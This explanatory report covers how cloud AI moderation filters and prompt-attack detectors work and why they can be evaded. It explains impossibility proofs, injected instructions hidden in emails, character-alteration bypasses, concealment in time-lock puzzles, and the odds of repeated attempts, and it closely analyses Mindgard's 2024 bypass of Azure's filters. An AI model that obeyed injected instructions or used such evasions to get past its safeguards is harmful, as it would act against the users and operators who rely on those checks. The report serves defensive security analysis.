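# Jailbreaks and prompt injection against cloud AI content moderation services, and what happens when moderation fails

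## What hosted moderation filters and prompt-attack detectors do

Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other companies that run large language models in the cloud also offer filters that examine the text going into and out of a model. A large language model is a program that generates text in response to a written input, called a prompt. A business that builds a customer-service assistant on such a model usually rents the model over the internet and leaves much of the screening to the provider's filters. Such a filter is called a guardrail, a general term for any check outside the model that examines its inputs or outputs and can block, change or flag them.

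Guardrails do two different jobs. A moderation filter scores text for harmful content such as hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. A prompt-attack detector checks for attempts to take control of the model, whatever their subject. A prompt attack can be polite and contain no offensive words, and violent text such as a chapter of a crime novel is usually not an attack.

Prompt attacks include jailbreaks and prompt injection, which overlap. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its own rules. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to override what the developer or the user intended. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in an email, a document or a web page that the model reads during a task.

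A jailbreak targets rules that come from the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system message) and from alignment training, which leads the model to refuse harmful requests. A guardrail is separate from both. Microsoft, for instance, screens text with dedicated classification models, which only sort text into categories. An attacker may therefore have to get past the classifier and then get the model to break its rules.

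### The path of one request

Suppose an employee of a furniture company asks an AI office assistant to summarise a supplier's email and enter the delivery date in a shared calendar. The application first assembles a prompt from the developer's system message, the earlier conversation, the employee's new message and the text of the email, which was written by someone outside the company.

The first check runs before the model answers. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a set of classifiers screens the prompt, and if one of them finds content that the customer's settings forbid, the application receives an error instead of a reply. Microsoft applies the harm categories and the detector for user attacks to the latest user message, but it looks for hidden instructions in documents only where the developer has put markers around the document text. If the furniture company's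 developer pastes the supplier's email into the prompt without those markers, the document check skips it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, similarly lets developers tag the user's text so that its guardrail evaluates only that part. System instructions, search results and conversation history left untagged then reach the model unscreened.

If the prompt passes, the model starts to respond, and its alignment training takes effect. The furniture assistant also has to write to a calendar, so it is an agent, a system in which the model can use other software, called tools. Microsoft offers two more checkpoints for agents, both still in preview. One examines the tool call, which contains the action the agent proposes and the data it would send. The other examines the tool response, which is whatever the tool sends back. If the application pastes the supplier's email into the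 prompt, the email arrives with the user input. If the agent fetches it from the mailbox, it arrives as a tool response, and a guardrail that covers only user input will not scan it.

An agent's guardrail also replaces the underlying model's guardrail. In Microsoft's example, the model's guardrail checks input and output for violence, and the agent's guardrail does the same at a different setting but has no violence control for tools. The agent's setting then applies to input and output, and nothing scans tool traffic for violence. An agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's.

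These services check the model's answer last. Without streaming, Microsoft withholds a blocked answer and returns a code giving the reason. In streaming mode, where text appears piece by piece, the service stops when a classifier detects forbidden content, so the user may already have read the beginning. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail instead replaces the answer with a message the customer wrote in advance, or masks only the sensitive details.

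The provider builds the classifiers and changes them from time to time. AWS, for example, updates its own automatically and recommends that customers keep testing. The customer decides which checks run, at which points and how strictly, and the customer's application has to handle the results. Each checkpoint also adds a delay, which Microsoft puts at roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. Microsoft advises customers with heavy traffic to start with only essential controls, which gives those customers a reason to leave some checkpoints empty.

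### From text to score to decision

Microsoft's moderation filter checks text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades the severity of each. The *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety, the service that supplies the classifiers, lists the grades as 0 (safe), 2 (low), 4 (medium) and 6 (high). Text that mentions these subjects can still score 0, for example when violent words appear in a news report or a medical text. Microsoft gives "You are the bomb!" as a safe example in the violence category.

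The score alone decides nothing. The customer sets a threshold for each category, and the filter blocks the text if the score in any category reaches that category's threshold. Take a paragraph from a fantasy novel in which two knights fight with swords, and suppose that the classifier returns these scores:

| Category | Score | Threshold 4 (medium) | Threshold 2 (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0 | pass | pass |
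| Sexual | 0 | pass | pass |
| Self-harm | 0 | pass | pass |
| Violence | 2 | pass | block |

A writing tool for adults with every threshold set to 4 allows the paragraph, while a children's game with its thresholds set to 2 blocks it based on the same scores. Microsoft's thresholds usually start at medium.

OpenAI's scores look similar but measure the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the content belongs in each category. In the sample result in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flags it only for violence. A customer who wants to be stricter can ignore the flags and apply a cut-off of 0.3, for example, to both categories. The result does not include the cut-off that OpenAI uses for flagging. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer asked OpenAI to publish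 it because customers otherwise have to guess. OpenAI also warns that customers may need to recalibrate their own cut-offs whenever it upgrades the model.

Severity and confidence are easy to confuse, but a threshold on one cannot replace a threshold on the other. A classifier may assign high confidence and low severity to a mild insult, and low confidence to a cryptic message that could be a serious threat. A customer who blocks only high-confidence results may then block the insult and let the threat through.

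Threshold labels add to the confusion. In Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, which covers Google's guardrail service, a threshold of "high" flags only near-certain violations and so blocks the least. Microsoft has described its thresholds inconsistently. Its *Configure content filters* correctly lists filtering at low, medium and high severity as the strictest configuration, but elsewhere Microsoft labels the "low" threshold, which flags everything from low severity upward, as the least restrictive. In September 2025 a customer, Kumar (2025), reported a similar mismatch in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, after four hours with Azure support over blocked content. In Kumar's own trial, the portal's "high" setting blocked more, the opposite of what the documentation led support staff to expect. This is one user's report on one version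 of the portal, but it is a good reason to check a threshold with test messages before relying on its name.

Wherever the threshold lies, the filter will make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful item that the filter lets through. A false positive is a harmless item that it blocks. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches:

recall = harmful items caught ÷ all harmful items

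If 50 messages in a batch of 1,000 are harmful and the filter catches 40, its recall is 80% and the 10 it misses are false negatives. If it also blocks 19 of the 950 harmless messages, its false-positive rate is 2%. Lowering the blocking threshold usually raises recall but also blocks more harmless messages. Recall alone is a poor measure of a filter, since a filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100%.

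Whether a miss or a false positive matters more depends on the use. Microsoft suggests stricter settings for children's games than for games for adults. Google Cloud says its most sensitive setting may suit prompt injection detection, where a miss can have serious consequences. It still advises customers to start with a less sensitive setting, because false positives would interrupt ordinary users.

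### Blocking and annotating

A guardrail does not always block what it detects. Microsoft distinguishes "annotate and block" from "annotate", which attaches the finding to the response but lets the request continue. In Microsoft's sample output, the result for a prompt attack has a "detected" field, which records whether the classifier recognised an attack, and a "filtered" field, which records whether the service blocked it. A result of "detected: true, filtered: false" means that the classifier flagged the prompt but the service still let it reach the model.

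Google and Amazon provide the same option under other names. Google Cloud calls it "inspect only" and recommends starting with it to learn how much legitimate traffic a new filter would block. The findings go to a log, so this mode is useful only if the customer has turned on logging. Amazon calls its version detect mode, which takes no action and returns the findings in a trace, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

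Annotation helps with tuning and monitoring only if a person or program acts on the annotations. An attack can reach the model because the classifier missed it or because the customer had told the service not to block, so a claim that an attack "got past" a filter doesn't always mean that detection failed. Microsoft lets every customer run its prompt-attack detectors in annotate-only mode, but customers need its approval to do the same for the four harm categories. For agents, Microsoft supports only annotating and blocking together.

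### Attacks from the user and attacks through documents

Microsoft's prompt-attack detector, Prompt Shields, began in November 2023 as Jailbreak Risk Detection, which dealt with attacks typed by the user. In March 2024 Microsoft renamed it and added a second detector for attacks contained in other people's documents. Zarfati (2024) explained in *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* that in a jailbreak the user attacks the developer's system, whereas in an indirect attack the attacker is a third party and the user may well be the victim.

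Zarfati illustrates the second case with an assistant that summarises email. A stranger sends the user a long, ordinary-looking email. Instructions near the end tell the assistant to look up another, private email and send part of it to an outside address. The user only asks for a summary, but to produce it, the application inserts the stranger's email into a prompt next to the developer's instructions. The model receives both sets of instructions as a single text, with no reliable sign of who wrote which.

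Attacks placed in documents are also harder to recognise by their wording than jailbreaks. A jailbreak tends to refer to the model's rules, because the user wants the model to drop them, but an instruction in a document can look like an ordinary request. For example, a request to forward this week's important messages is normal if the mailbox's owner types it but an attack if it appears in an email from someone else. The detector needs to know where the words came from to tell the two apart. This is why the developer's markers around documents matter so much, and why Microsoft runs two shields at different points. It scans for user attacks at the user input, and for document attacks at both the user input and the tool response. The document shield may not be on by default, since Microsoft's default policies for text models include user attacks but do not list document attacks.

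Spotlighting addresses the same problem by changing how a document looks, so that the model itself can more easily separate material to read from instructions to follow. Zarfati described two early versions. One puts special markers before and after the document. The other, datamarking, repeats a marker throughout the text so that every part shows where it came from. Zarfati reported that datamarking gave significantly better protection than markers at the two ends.

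The current version of spotlighting in Prompt Shields goes further and rewrites the whole document in base-64, a standard way of representing data with a limited set of letters, digits and symbols. The model can still read the content, which is now in a different form from the developer's and user's instructions. Microsoft notes that the encoded document is longer, which raises the bill and can push a large file over the size limit, and that the model sometimes mentions the encoding to users, which can confuse them. Spotlighting is in preview and off by default.

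Spotlighting encodes a document to make the model less likely to obey instructions hidden in it, and how much less depends on the model. Microsoft's promotional post *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* says Spotlighting improves the ability of Prompt Shields to "detect and block" indirect attacks, but the technical description supports a more modest claim, because encoding a document does not detect anything. Spotlighting works for models but not yet for agents, which can act on a hidden instruction by sending a message or changing a file.

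### How the other providers' services compare

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Google's Model Armor and OpenAI's Moderation partly overlap with Microsoft's filters. The main differences are in how they handle prompt attacks and who does the blocking.

| Provider | Harmful content | Prompt attacks | What happens on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Four categories, graded by severity | Separate detectors for user input and documents | The service blocks or annotates |
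| AWS | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct | A category within the content filters | The service substitutes a prepared message, masks details or only reports |
| Google Cloud | Hate speech, harassment, sexual and dangerous content, by confidence | One detector for injection and jailbreaks | The service returns a verdict, and the calling software blocks; or it only logs |
| OpenAI | Thirteen categories, scored from 0 to 1 | No category | The service returns scores, and the customer's application decides |

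Bedrock Guardrails comes closest to a complete checkpoint. AWS evaluates the input against all the customer's policies in parallel, and if any policy blocks it, the service discards the model's output and sends the user a prepared message. Customers can also use the guardrail without a Bedrock model. Google's Model Armor also works with models on other companies' clouds. It examines each prompt and response separately and keeps no record of the conversation, so it cannot judge a message in light of earlier ones. Google has one filter that customers cannot switch off, which detects references to child sexual abuse material.

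OpenAI's service differs from the others in that the model "still generates normally" when a developer requests moderation scores together with an answer. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, so the scores give no protection if a developer never reads them. With streaming, the scores arrive only after the complete answer, which is too late for an application that has been showing the text as it came. None of the thirteen categories covers prompt attacks, so the filter has no category for an injected instruction to forward a harmless-looking file. This is not a failed detection, because OpenAI does not offer the service as a prompt-attack detector.

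### Bypass, compliance and harm

A bypass occurs when a guardrail lets through an input it should have stopped. It is a false negative from the attacker's point of view. Several other things must then happen before anyone suffers damage.

An online bookshop's assistant, for example, might be allowed to offer discounts of up to 10%. A bypass occurs when a customer writes a message designed to make the assistant exceed that limit and the prompt-attack detector, which should block the message, lets it through. The attack can still fail at the next step if the model answers that 10% is the most it can offer. If the model instead promises 90%, it has complied, but the shop loses nothing if the checkout software rejects any discount above the limit. Harm occurs when the checkout, or a clerk who trusts the assistant, applies the 90% discount.

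The chance of harm by this route is a product:

P(harm through a bypass) = P(bypass) × P(compliance, given a bypass) × P(harm, given both)

Suppose 90 of 100 attacks pass the detector, the model complies with 9 of those 90, and the checkout rejects all 9 discounts. The bypass rate is 90%, the rate of successful manipulation is 9%, and the loss is zero. Testing the detector alone measures only the bypass rate. The same bypass rate could lead to large losses with a different model or a checkout that doesn't limit discounts.

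Flags on outputs need the same care. OpenAI points out that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, so a flag on an answer does not prove that the model complied. Harm can also occur without an attack for the detector to catch. For example, the bookshop's assistant might offer 90% off to a customer who simply asked twice.

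## Theoretical reasons why a separate filter can be evaded

A provider can make bypasses less likely by improving its filter. Several groups of theorists argue that it cannot rule them out entirely while the filter is separate from the model and uses less compute than the model does.

Developers train a moderation filter or prompt-attack detector on texts labeled harmful or harmless. The resulting classifier must then judge texts unlike any it was trained on, and two classifiers can do so differently. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guardrails with four filters of the kind used to clean training data. The filters missed the categories that the guardrails flagged most, including privacy and political speech, and the guardrails also differed from one another. Some of this disagreement reflects different policies rather than mistakes, but it shows that a text that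 one classifier flags can pass another.

The filter is also usually smaller than the model it protects, because it runs on every request and adds its own cost and delay to the model's. *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) notes that filters "have to be smaller and quicker than the model itself". *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama Guard 4, a filter model from Meta with about 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Models such as GPT-5 are much larger.

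A large model can understand some texts that a small classifier used as a filter cannot. The dangerous ones look harmless to the filter but contain an instruction the model can follow. A text that neither can interpret has little effect, and if both can interpret it, the filter has a fair chance of stopping it.

These premises make such inputs likely for any given pair of filter and model, but they don't prove that any exist. Recognising a harmful request is often easier than answering it, so a filter may not need the model's full ability. A filter could also block whatever it can't interpret and accept more false positives. The formal results matter because some of them rule out these possibilities.

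### What the impossibility results prove

The result that follows the informal argument most closely comes from an earlier version of the same work, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which conceal a message until someone has done a fixed amount of computation. In the best-known kind, the solver takes a number r, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times to reach

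r^(2^t) mod n

Cryptographers believe that the solver has to do the squarings one after another, so that extra computers don't help. The person who made n by multiplying two primes has a shortcut. For example, if r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77, the solver needs ten squarings to reach 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 directly. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large t, so solving one takes much longer than making it.

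Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The harmful prompts in the proof hide their instruction in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. These prompts look like ordinary traffic, so a filter that blocked everything resembling them would also block harmless users.

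The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter has much less computing time than the model, and that it cannot look inside the model. Ball and colleagues also constructed the model for the proof, and in 2025 they acknowledged that its behaviour may be contrived. Their 2026 version replies that an outside body's filter has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good answer to a regulator or customer who hopes for a single filter to fit all models. It matters less to a provider that knows which model it is protecting, because the theorem doesn't show that this particular model would respond to concealed instructions. Experiments, such as the 2024 test of Microsoft's service, are needed to find out whether real pairs of filter and model have the weakness.

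Ball and colleagues' result for output filters holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. When harm is easy to recognise, they say, an output filter is trivial to build. Much of what moderation filters look for, such as slurs or graphic violence, is closer to the easy case.

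Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, and some newer detectors have that access. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes detected high-stakes conversations, often earlier and with less computation than text classifiers. But the detector in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) works only for one model and needs that model's activations, which a guardrail sold for use with other companies' models generally can't obtain. Probes can also be evaded. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a probe on an older open model. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, it scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time, yet it blocked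 none of the prompts that an attacker had adapted to it.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had earlier reached a pessimistic conclusion about filtering outputs, without comparing the computing power of filter and model. They first apply Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. So no filter can correctly judge every program a model might write. They note that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and process texts of limited length.

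Their other theorem does cover texts of limited length. Suppose a model can give only four answers, A, B, C and D, and the provider forbids C and D. If the user and the model share a code in which A stands for C and B for D, then A and B convey the forbidden content too. The provider doesn't know which codes its users know, so the only consistent policies are to forbid all four answers or none. The proof requires a model that can apply any such code correctly, which real models may not manage without extra tools. It also sets a very demanding standard for the filter, under which even a weather report is suspect because someone may have agreed in advance that it means something else.

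Glukhov and colleagues add that a user can combine permitted answers from separate conversations into a forbidden one. A filter that keeps no record between messages, such as Google's Model Armor, cannot detect this.

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a filter that rewrites prompts instead of blocking them cannot leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly, and make every result safe all at once. Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 according to their risk, and only those below 0.5 are safe. The filter leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it makes no sudden jumps, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe. The theorem excludes filters that block prompts, output filters and human review, so it doesn't apply to the block-or-allow decisions that hosted services mostly make.

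*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every finite text, an error-free filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would ever take a harmful action, and every filter for that ban makes infinitely many errors.

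Infinitely many errors can still be rare. Amer and colleagues show that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error: the mistakes may all fall on texts that almost nobody writes. If outputs have a maximum length, an error-free filter even exists in principle, although finding or running it could be prohibitively expensive. An attacker, however, looks for the rare texts on purpose. If attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ, and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least

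α × σ × λ

Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time and causes $10,000 of damage each time they succeed. The expected loss is at least $5 per use, even if the filter handles 99.9% of all traffic correctly. A filter with a low average error can therefore be useful or seriously weak, depending on who sends the inputs.

### No firm boundary between instructions and data

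Prompt injection adds a difficulty that has little to do with the filter's size. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasted prompt injection with an older website flaw in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, an attacker can enter text that the database runs as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database treats that text as data whatever it contains.

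A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. It receives a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can train it to prioritize their instructions, or they can mark which parts of the input are data, but David C describes these methods as an attempt to overlay the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never be remedied as completely as SQL injection can be. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that outsiders can trick into using its privileges on their behalf. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats delimiters and role labels, such as the document markers that Microsoft's detector relies on, as useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

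Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this observation into a theorem. They ask how well anyone could tell from a model's internal representation of a piece of text whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9, the best possible guess is wrong 5% of the time. The distributions of initial representations must overlap, because a word such as "the" has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that there is also overlap in the later representations, which depend on context and drive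 the model's decisions. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it does not rule out training that makes the error very small.

It also does not apply to systems that enforce the separation by design, for instance by having software outside the model authorise each action. The bookshop's checkout, which rejects any discount above 10%, works this way. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions without error if it observes every action and can stop each one. This is why David C puts more weight on limiting what a system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model. A rule that limits actions is harder to write when the action is sometimes legitimate, such as sending an email, and it does not stop harmful text from reaching a reader.

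### The arithmetic of layers

Providers combine imperfect checks in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If harm means that a harmful answer reaches the user, an output filter takes the place of the bookshop's checkout in the earlier formula:

P(harm) = P(input filter misses) × P(model complies, given that miss) × P(output filter misses, given both)

If each of three layers fails on 10% of the inputs that reach it, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. The second and third rates apply only to inputs that got past the earlier layers, so rates measured on all inputs can be used only if the layers fail independently. If the same inputs defeat all three layers, the second and third rates are 100% and the chance of harm is 10%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example with ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail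 together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

Between these extremes, Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for two layers with failure rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures. The table applies the formula to two layers that each fail 10% of the time. The last column adds a third layer, assuming that all three succeed or fail together in a share ρ of cases and independently in the rest. The figures are illustrative.

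| Correlation ρ | Two layers both fail | Three layers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the three-layer failure rate about eleven times as high as it would be if the layers failed independently, and at 0.5 the third layer hardly helps.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures on 560 proposed agent actions that a safeguard should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43. When Yang paired one judge with hand-written rules that missed 13.4% by themselves, the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the rate expected from independent layers. The tests included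 no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and an attacker who knows the rules can write around them. The rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a set they had not targeted.

Making an extra layer more accurate does not necessarily make it more useful. Yang expanded the rules and reduced the number of cases they missed by a fifth, but the added rules caught nothing that a set of three judges had let through. Using a better judge does not ensure that its errors are independent of the other judges' errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate.

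Why safeguards fail together is less clear. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards and found no pair whose failures were clearly more correlated than those of two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, with or without a safeguard. Correlated failures reduce the benefit of adding another layer, but the new layer still lowers the risk if it blocks something the others admit.

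### Repeated attempts and the defenders' reply

Attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

Real attempts are seldom independent. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 document on testing its model Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Independent attempts at 17.8% would have reached 98% by the twentieth. Injections evidently succeeded quickly in some cases and never in others, so a formula that assumes independence can overstate how much repeated attempts help. Even with the safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. Across models, the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key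 Update* (2025) put skilled attackers' success rate at about half when they had ten attempts.

Defenders reply that a filter doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having, because it makes attacks slower and more conspicuous. With the same illustrative 0.1% chance per attempt, a limit of ten attempts cuts the attacker's overall chance from 63% to about 1%. Detection works even without a fixed limit. Suppose that each failed attempt carries a 5% risk that the provider notices and closes the account. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

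0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 2%

The attacker would then need about 50 accounts, on average, for one success. Glukhov and colleagues favour this approach, and urge providers to treat filtering as a security problem and to use access controls and user monitoring. David C similarly recommends logging, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the failed attempts can give early warning. Some measurements of what attackers spend are available from public challenges.

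The benefit depends on whether the provider can link the attempts. An attacker who practises on a copy of the filter, or on a similar one elsewhere, leaves the provider no record of failed attempts. Indirect injection also weakens limits on individual accounts, because someone who sends the same malicious email to 1,000 employees makes 1,000 attempts while each employee's account shows only one.

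## The 2024 test of Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety

In early 2024 the security company Mindgard tested whether altered text could get past two Microsoft filters, the moderation filter in Azure AI Content Safety and the prompt-attack detector Prompt Shields. Mindgard began at Lancaster University in England and sells automated security testing for AI systems. Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes how the testers sent text to each filter, altered it, sent it again, and compared how much the filter detected each time.

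The testers placed both filters in front of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosted on Azure. They could see each filter's results but not its inner workings. They altered characters or whole words while trying to keep the meaning clear to a reader.

Mindgard tested the moderation filter on 1,000 samples from a white supremacist forum, 109 labeled hateful and 891 labeled harmless. It counted a severity score of 4 (medium) or higher as a detection, and an alteration as successful if it brought the score below 4. A sample that dropped from 4 to 2 therefore counted as an evasion, although a customer with a threshold of 2 would still have blocked it.

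Prompt Shields returns a verdict without a score. The testers gave it a separate set of jailbreak prompts and counted an evasion when the verdict changed from attack to harmless. They did not publish the number of prompts. The prompts were attacks by a user, so the test did not cover instructions hidden in documents.

### What the percentages mean

Before any alteration, Mindgard reported a "detection accuracy" of 90% for the moderation filter and 89.03% for Prompt Shields. It then gave the effect of each alteration as a percentage change, without saying whether it meant percentage points or a share of the starting figure. Only the second reading works. One kind of character change raised detection by Prompt Shields by 12.32%. Adding 12.32 points to 89.03% would give an impossible 101.35%, but

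89.03% × 1.1232 ≈ 100%

The last column of this table applies the same calculation to the other results.

| Filter | Alteration | Reported change | Detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Characters | down 83.05% to 100% | 15.3% to 0% |
| Moderation | Words | down by up to 58.49% | 37.4% at worst |
| Prompt Shields | Characters, four kinds | down 78.24% to 100% | 19.4% to 0% |
| Prompt Shields | Characters, one kind | up 12.32% | 100% |
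| Prompt Shields | Words | down 5.13% to 12.82% | 84.5% to 77.6% |

Character changes reduced detection by far the most. Word changes considerably weakened the moderation filter but had little effect on Prompt Shields, and perhaps almost none. The figures 5.13% and 12.82% equal 4 and 10 out of 78, the number of jailbreak prompts in the same testers' follow-up, *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025). If the two figures are the share of all prompts that Prompt Shields missed after the change, they are close to the 11% it missed without any change.

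The moderation filter's 90% is harder to interpret. If it is recall, the filter caught about 98 of the 109 hateful samples at first and only about 17 after the least effective character change. If it is accuracy over all 1,000 samples, it reveals very little, because a filter that flagged nothing would be right about the 891 harmless samples and score 89.1%. Very different filters could reach 90%:

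| Hateful samples caught | Harmless samples flagged | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89.1% | 0% |
| 9 | 0 | 90% | 8% |
| 59 | 50 | 90% | 54% |
| 109 | 100 | 90% | 100% |

The reported falls almost certainly describe hateful samples alone, because a 100% fall in accuracy over the whole set would mean that the filter missed every hateful sample and also flagged every harmless one. This makes it more likely that the 90% baseline describes hateful samples alone too, but Mindgard may have calculated the baseline and the falls differently. No whole number of samples out of 109 or 98 comes to 83.05% or 58.49%, so the testers may have averaged several runs or left some samples out.

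Mindgard's press release of 29 October 2024 probably attached one figure to the wrong filter. SecurityInfoWatch's version of the release, *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft's Azure AI system filters*, reports that character changes reduced moderation from 90% to 19.37%, and Knowles (2024) repeated the figure in *Mindgard reveals vulnerabilities in Azure AI content safety*. A fall of 83.05% from 90% would leave 15.3%, while a fall of 78.24% from the 89.03% baseline of Prompt Shields leaves 19.37%.

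The release reported a fall from 89% to 7% for Prompt Shields. The 7% could be an average over the four kinds of character change that worked. But wrongly subtracting 83.05 points from the moderation filter's 90% also gives about 7%, so the figures for the two filters may have been swapped. The release and parts of Mindgard's own post also misname Microsoft's detector "Prompt Guard", which is a Meta product.

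The central result survives all this. A fall of 100% leaves nothing on any reading, and Mindgard reported one for each filter.

### The samples and their labels

Mindgard did not name its forum dataset, but the description fits the one in *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (de Gibert, Perez and colleagues, 2018), which consists of single sentences from the website Stormfront. In that dataset, 11.29% of the sentences are hateful, close to the 10.9% in Mindgard's sample. Annotators labelled a sentence hateful if it deliberately attacked a specific group because of the group's identity.

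Some of those labels depend on text that a filter would not have seen. De Gibert and colleagues let annotators look up earlier posts in a conversation, and the annotators did so for 22.7% of the hateful sentences. At that rate, the filter would have received about 25 of Mindgard's 109 hateful samples without the earlier posts that annotators had looked up before labeling them.

The annotators also disagreed with one another at times. They gave the same label about 91% of the time, but most sentences were plainly harmless, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was only about 0.6.

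Microsoft's criteria for hate also differ from the annotators'. In Microsoft's current definitions, *Harm categories*, a prejudiced or stereotyping remark about a group is level 3 on a detailed scale from 0 to 7. Direct insults and slurs start at level 4. The service reports level 3 as 2 on the shorter scale, which is below Mindgard's threshold. An annotator could therefore call a sentence hateful and the filter could score it 2 without either misapplying its own rules.

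These difficulties affect the baseline much more than the falls from it, which is the main strength of a before-and-after design. If an alteration leaves a sentence's meaning unchanged, a filter that scored it 4 before should score it 4 afterwards, whether or not the original label was right.

The test lacked a control set of harmless text with the same alterations. The only character change that raised Prompt Shields' detection rate to 100% may have made the attacks easier to recognise, or the detector may flag that kind of alteration itself, in which case it would also block harmless messages that contain it. Mindgard did not report testing Prompt Shields on harmless prompts or give a false-positive rate for either filter, so its results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

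### From a missed detection to harm

The test measured only the first of the three probabilities in the bookshop example, the chance of a bypass. GPT-3.5 Turbo was running behind the filters, but Mindgard published no figures on how often the model complied with requests that got through. It might have failed to understand the altered text or refused because of its alignment training. The experiment confirms theorists' expectation that a filter can miss altered text, but it doesn't show that the model still follows that text. In their follow-up, Hackett and colleagues said they had checked that altered prompts still worked, but called for more rigorous measurement of how alterations affect an attack's success.

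Even if the model had complied, its answer would still have had to pass the moderation filter. A model that receives altered text may well answer in ordinary spelling, which the filter handles much better. In *Security researchers circumvent Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety*, CSO, a trade publication for security managers, reports Mindgard's claim that Microsoft's filters would not block the generation of harmful content. The published figures do not establish this, because they include no results for the model's answers.

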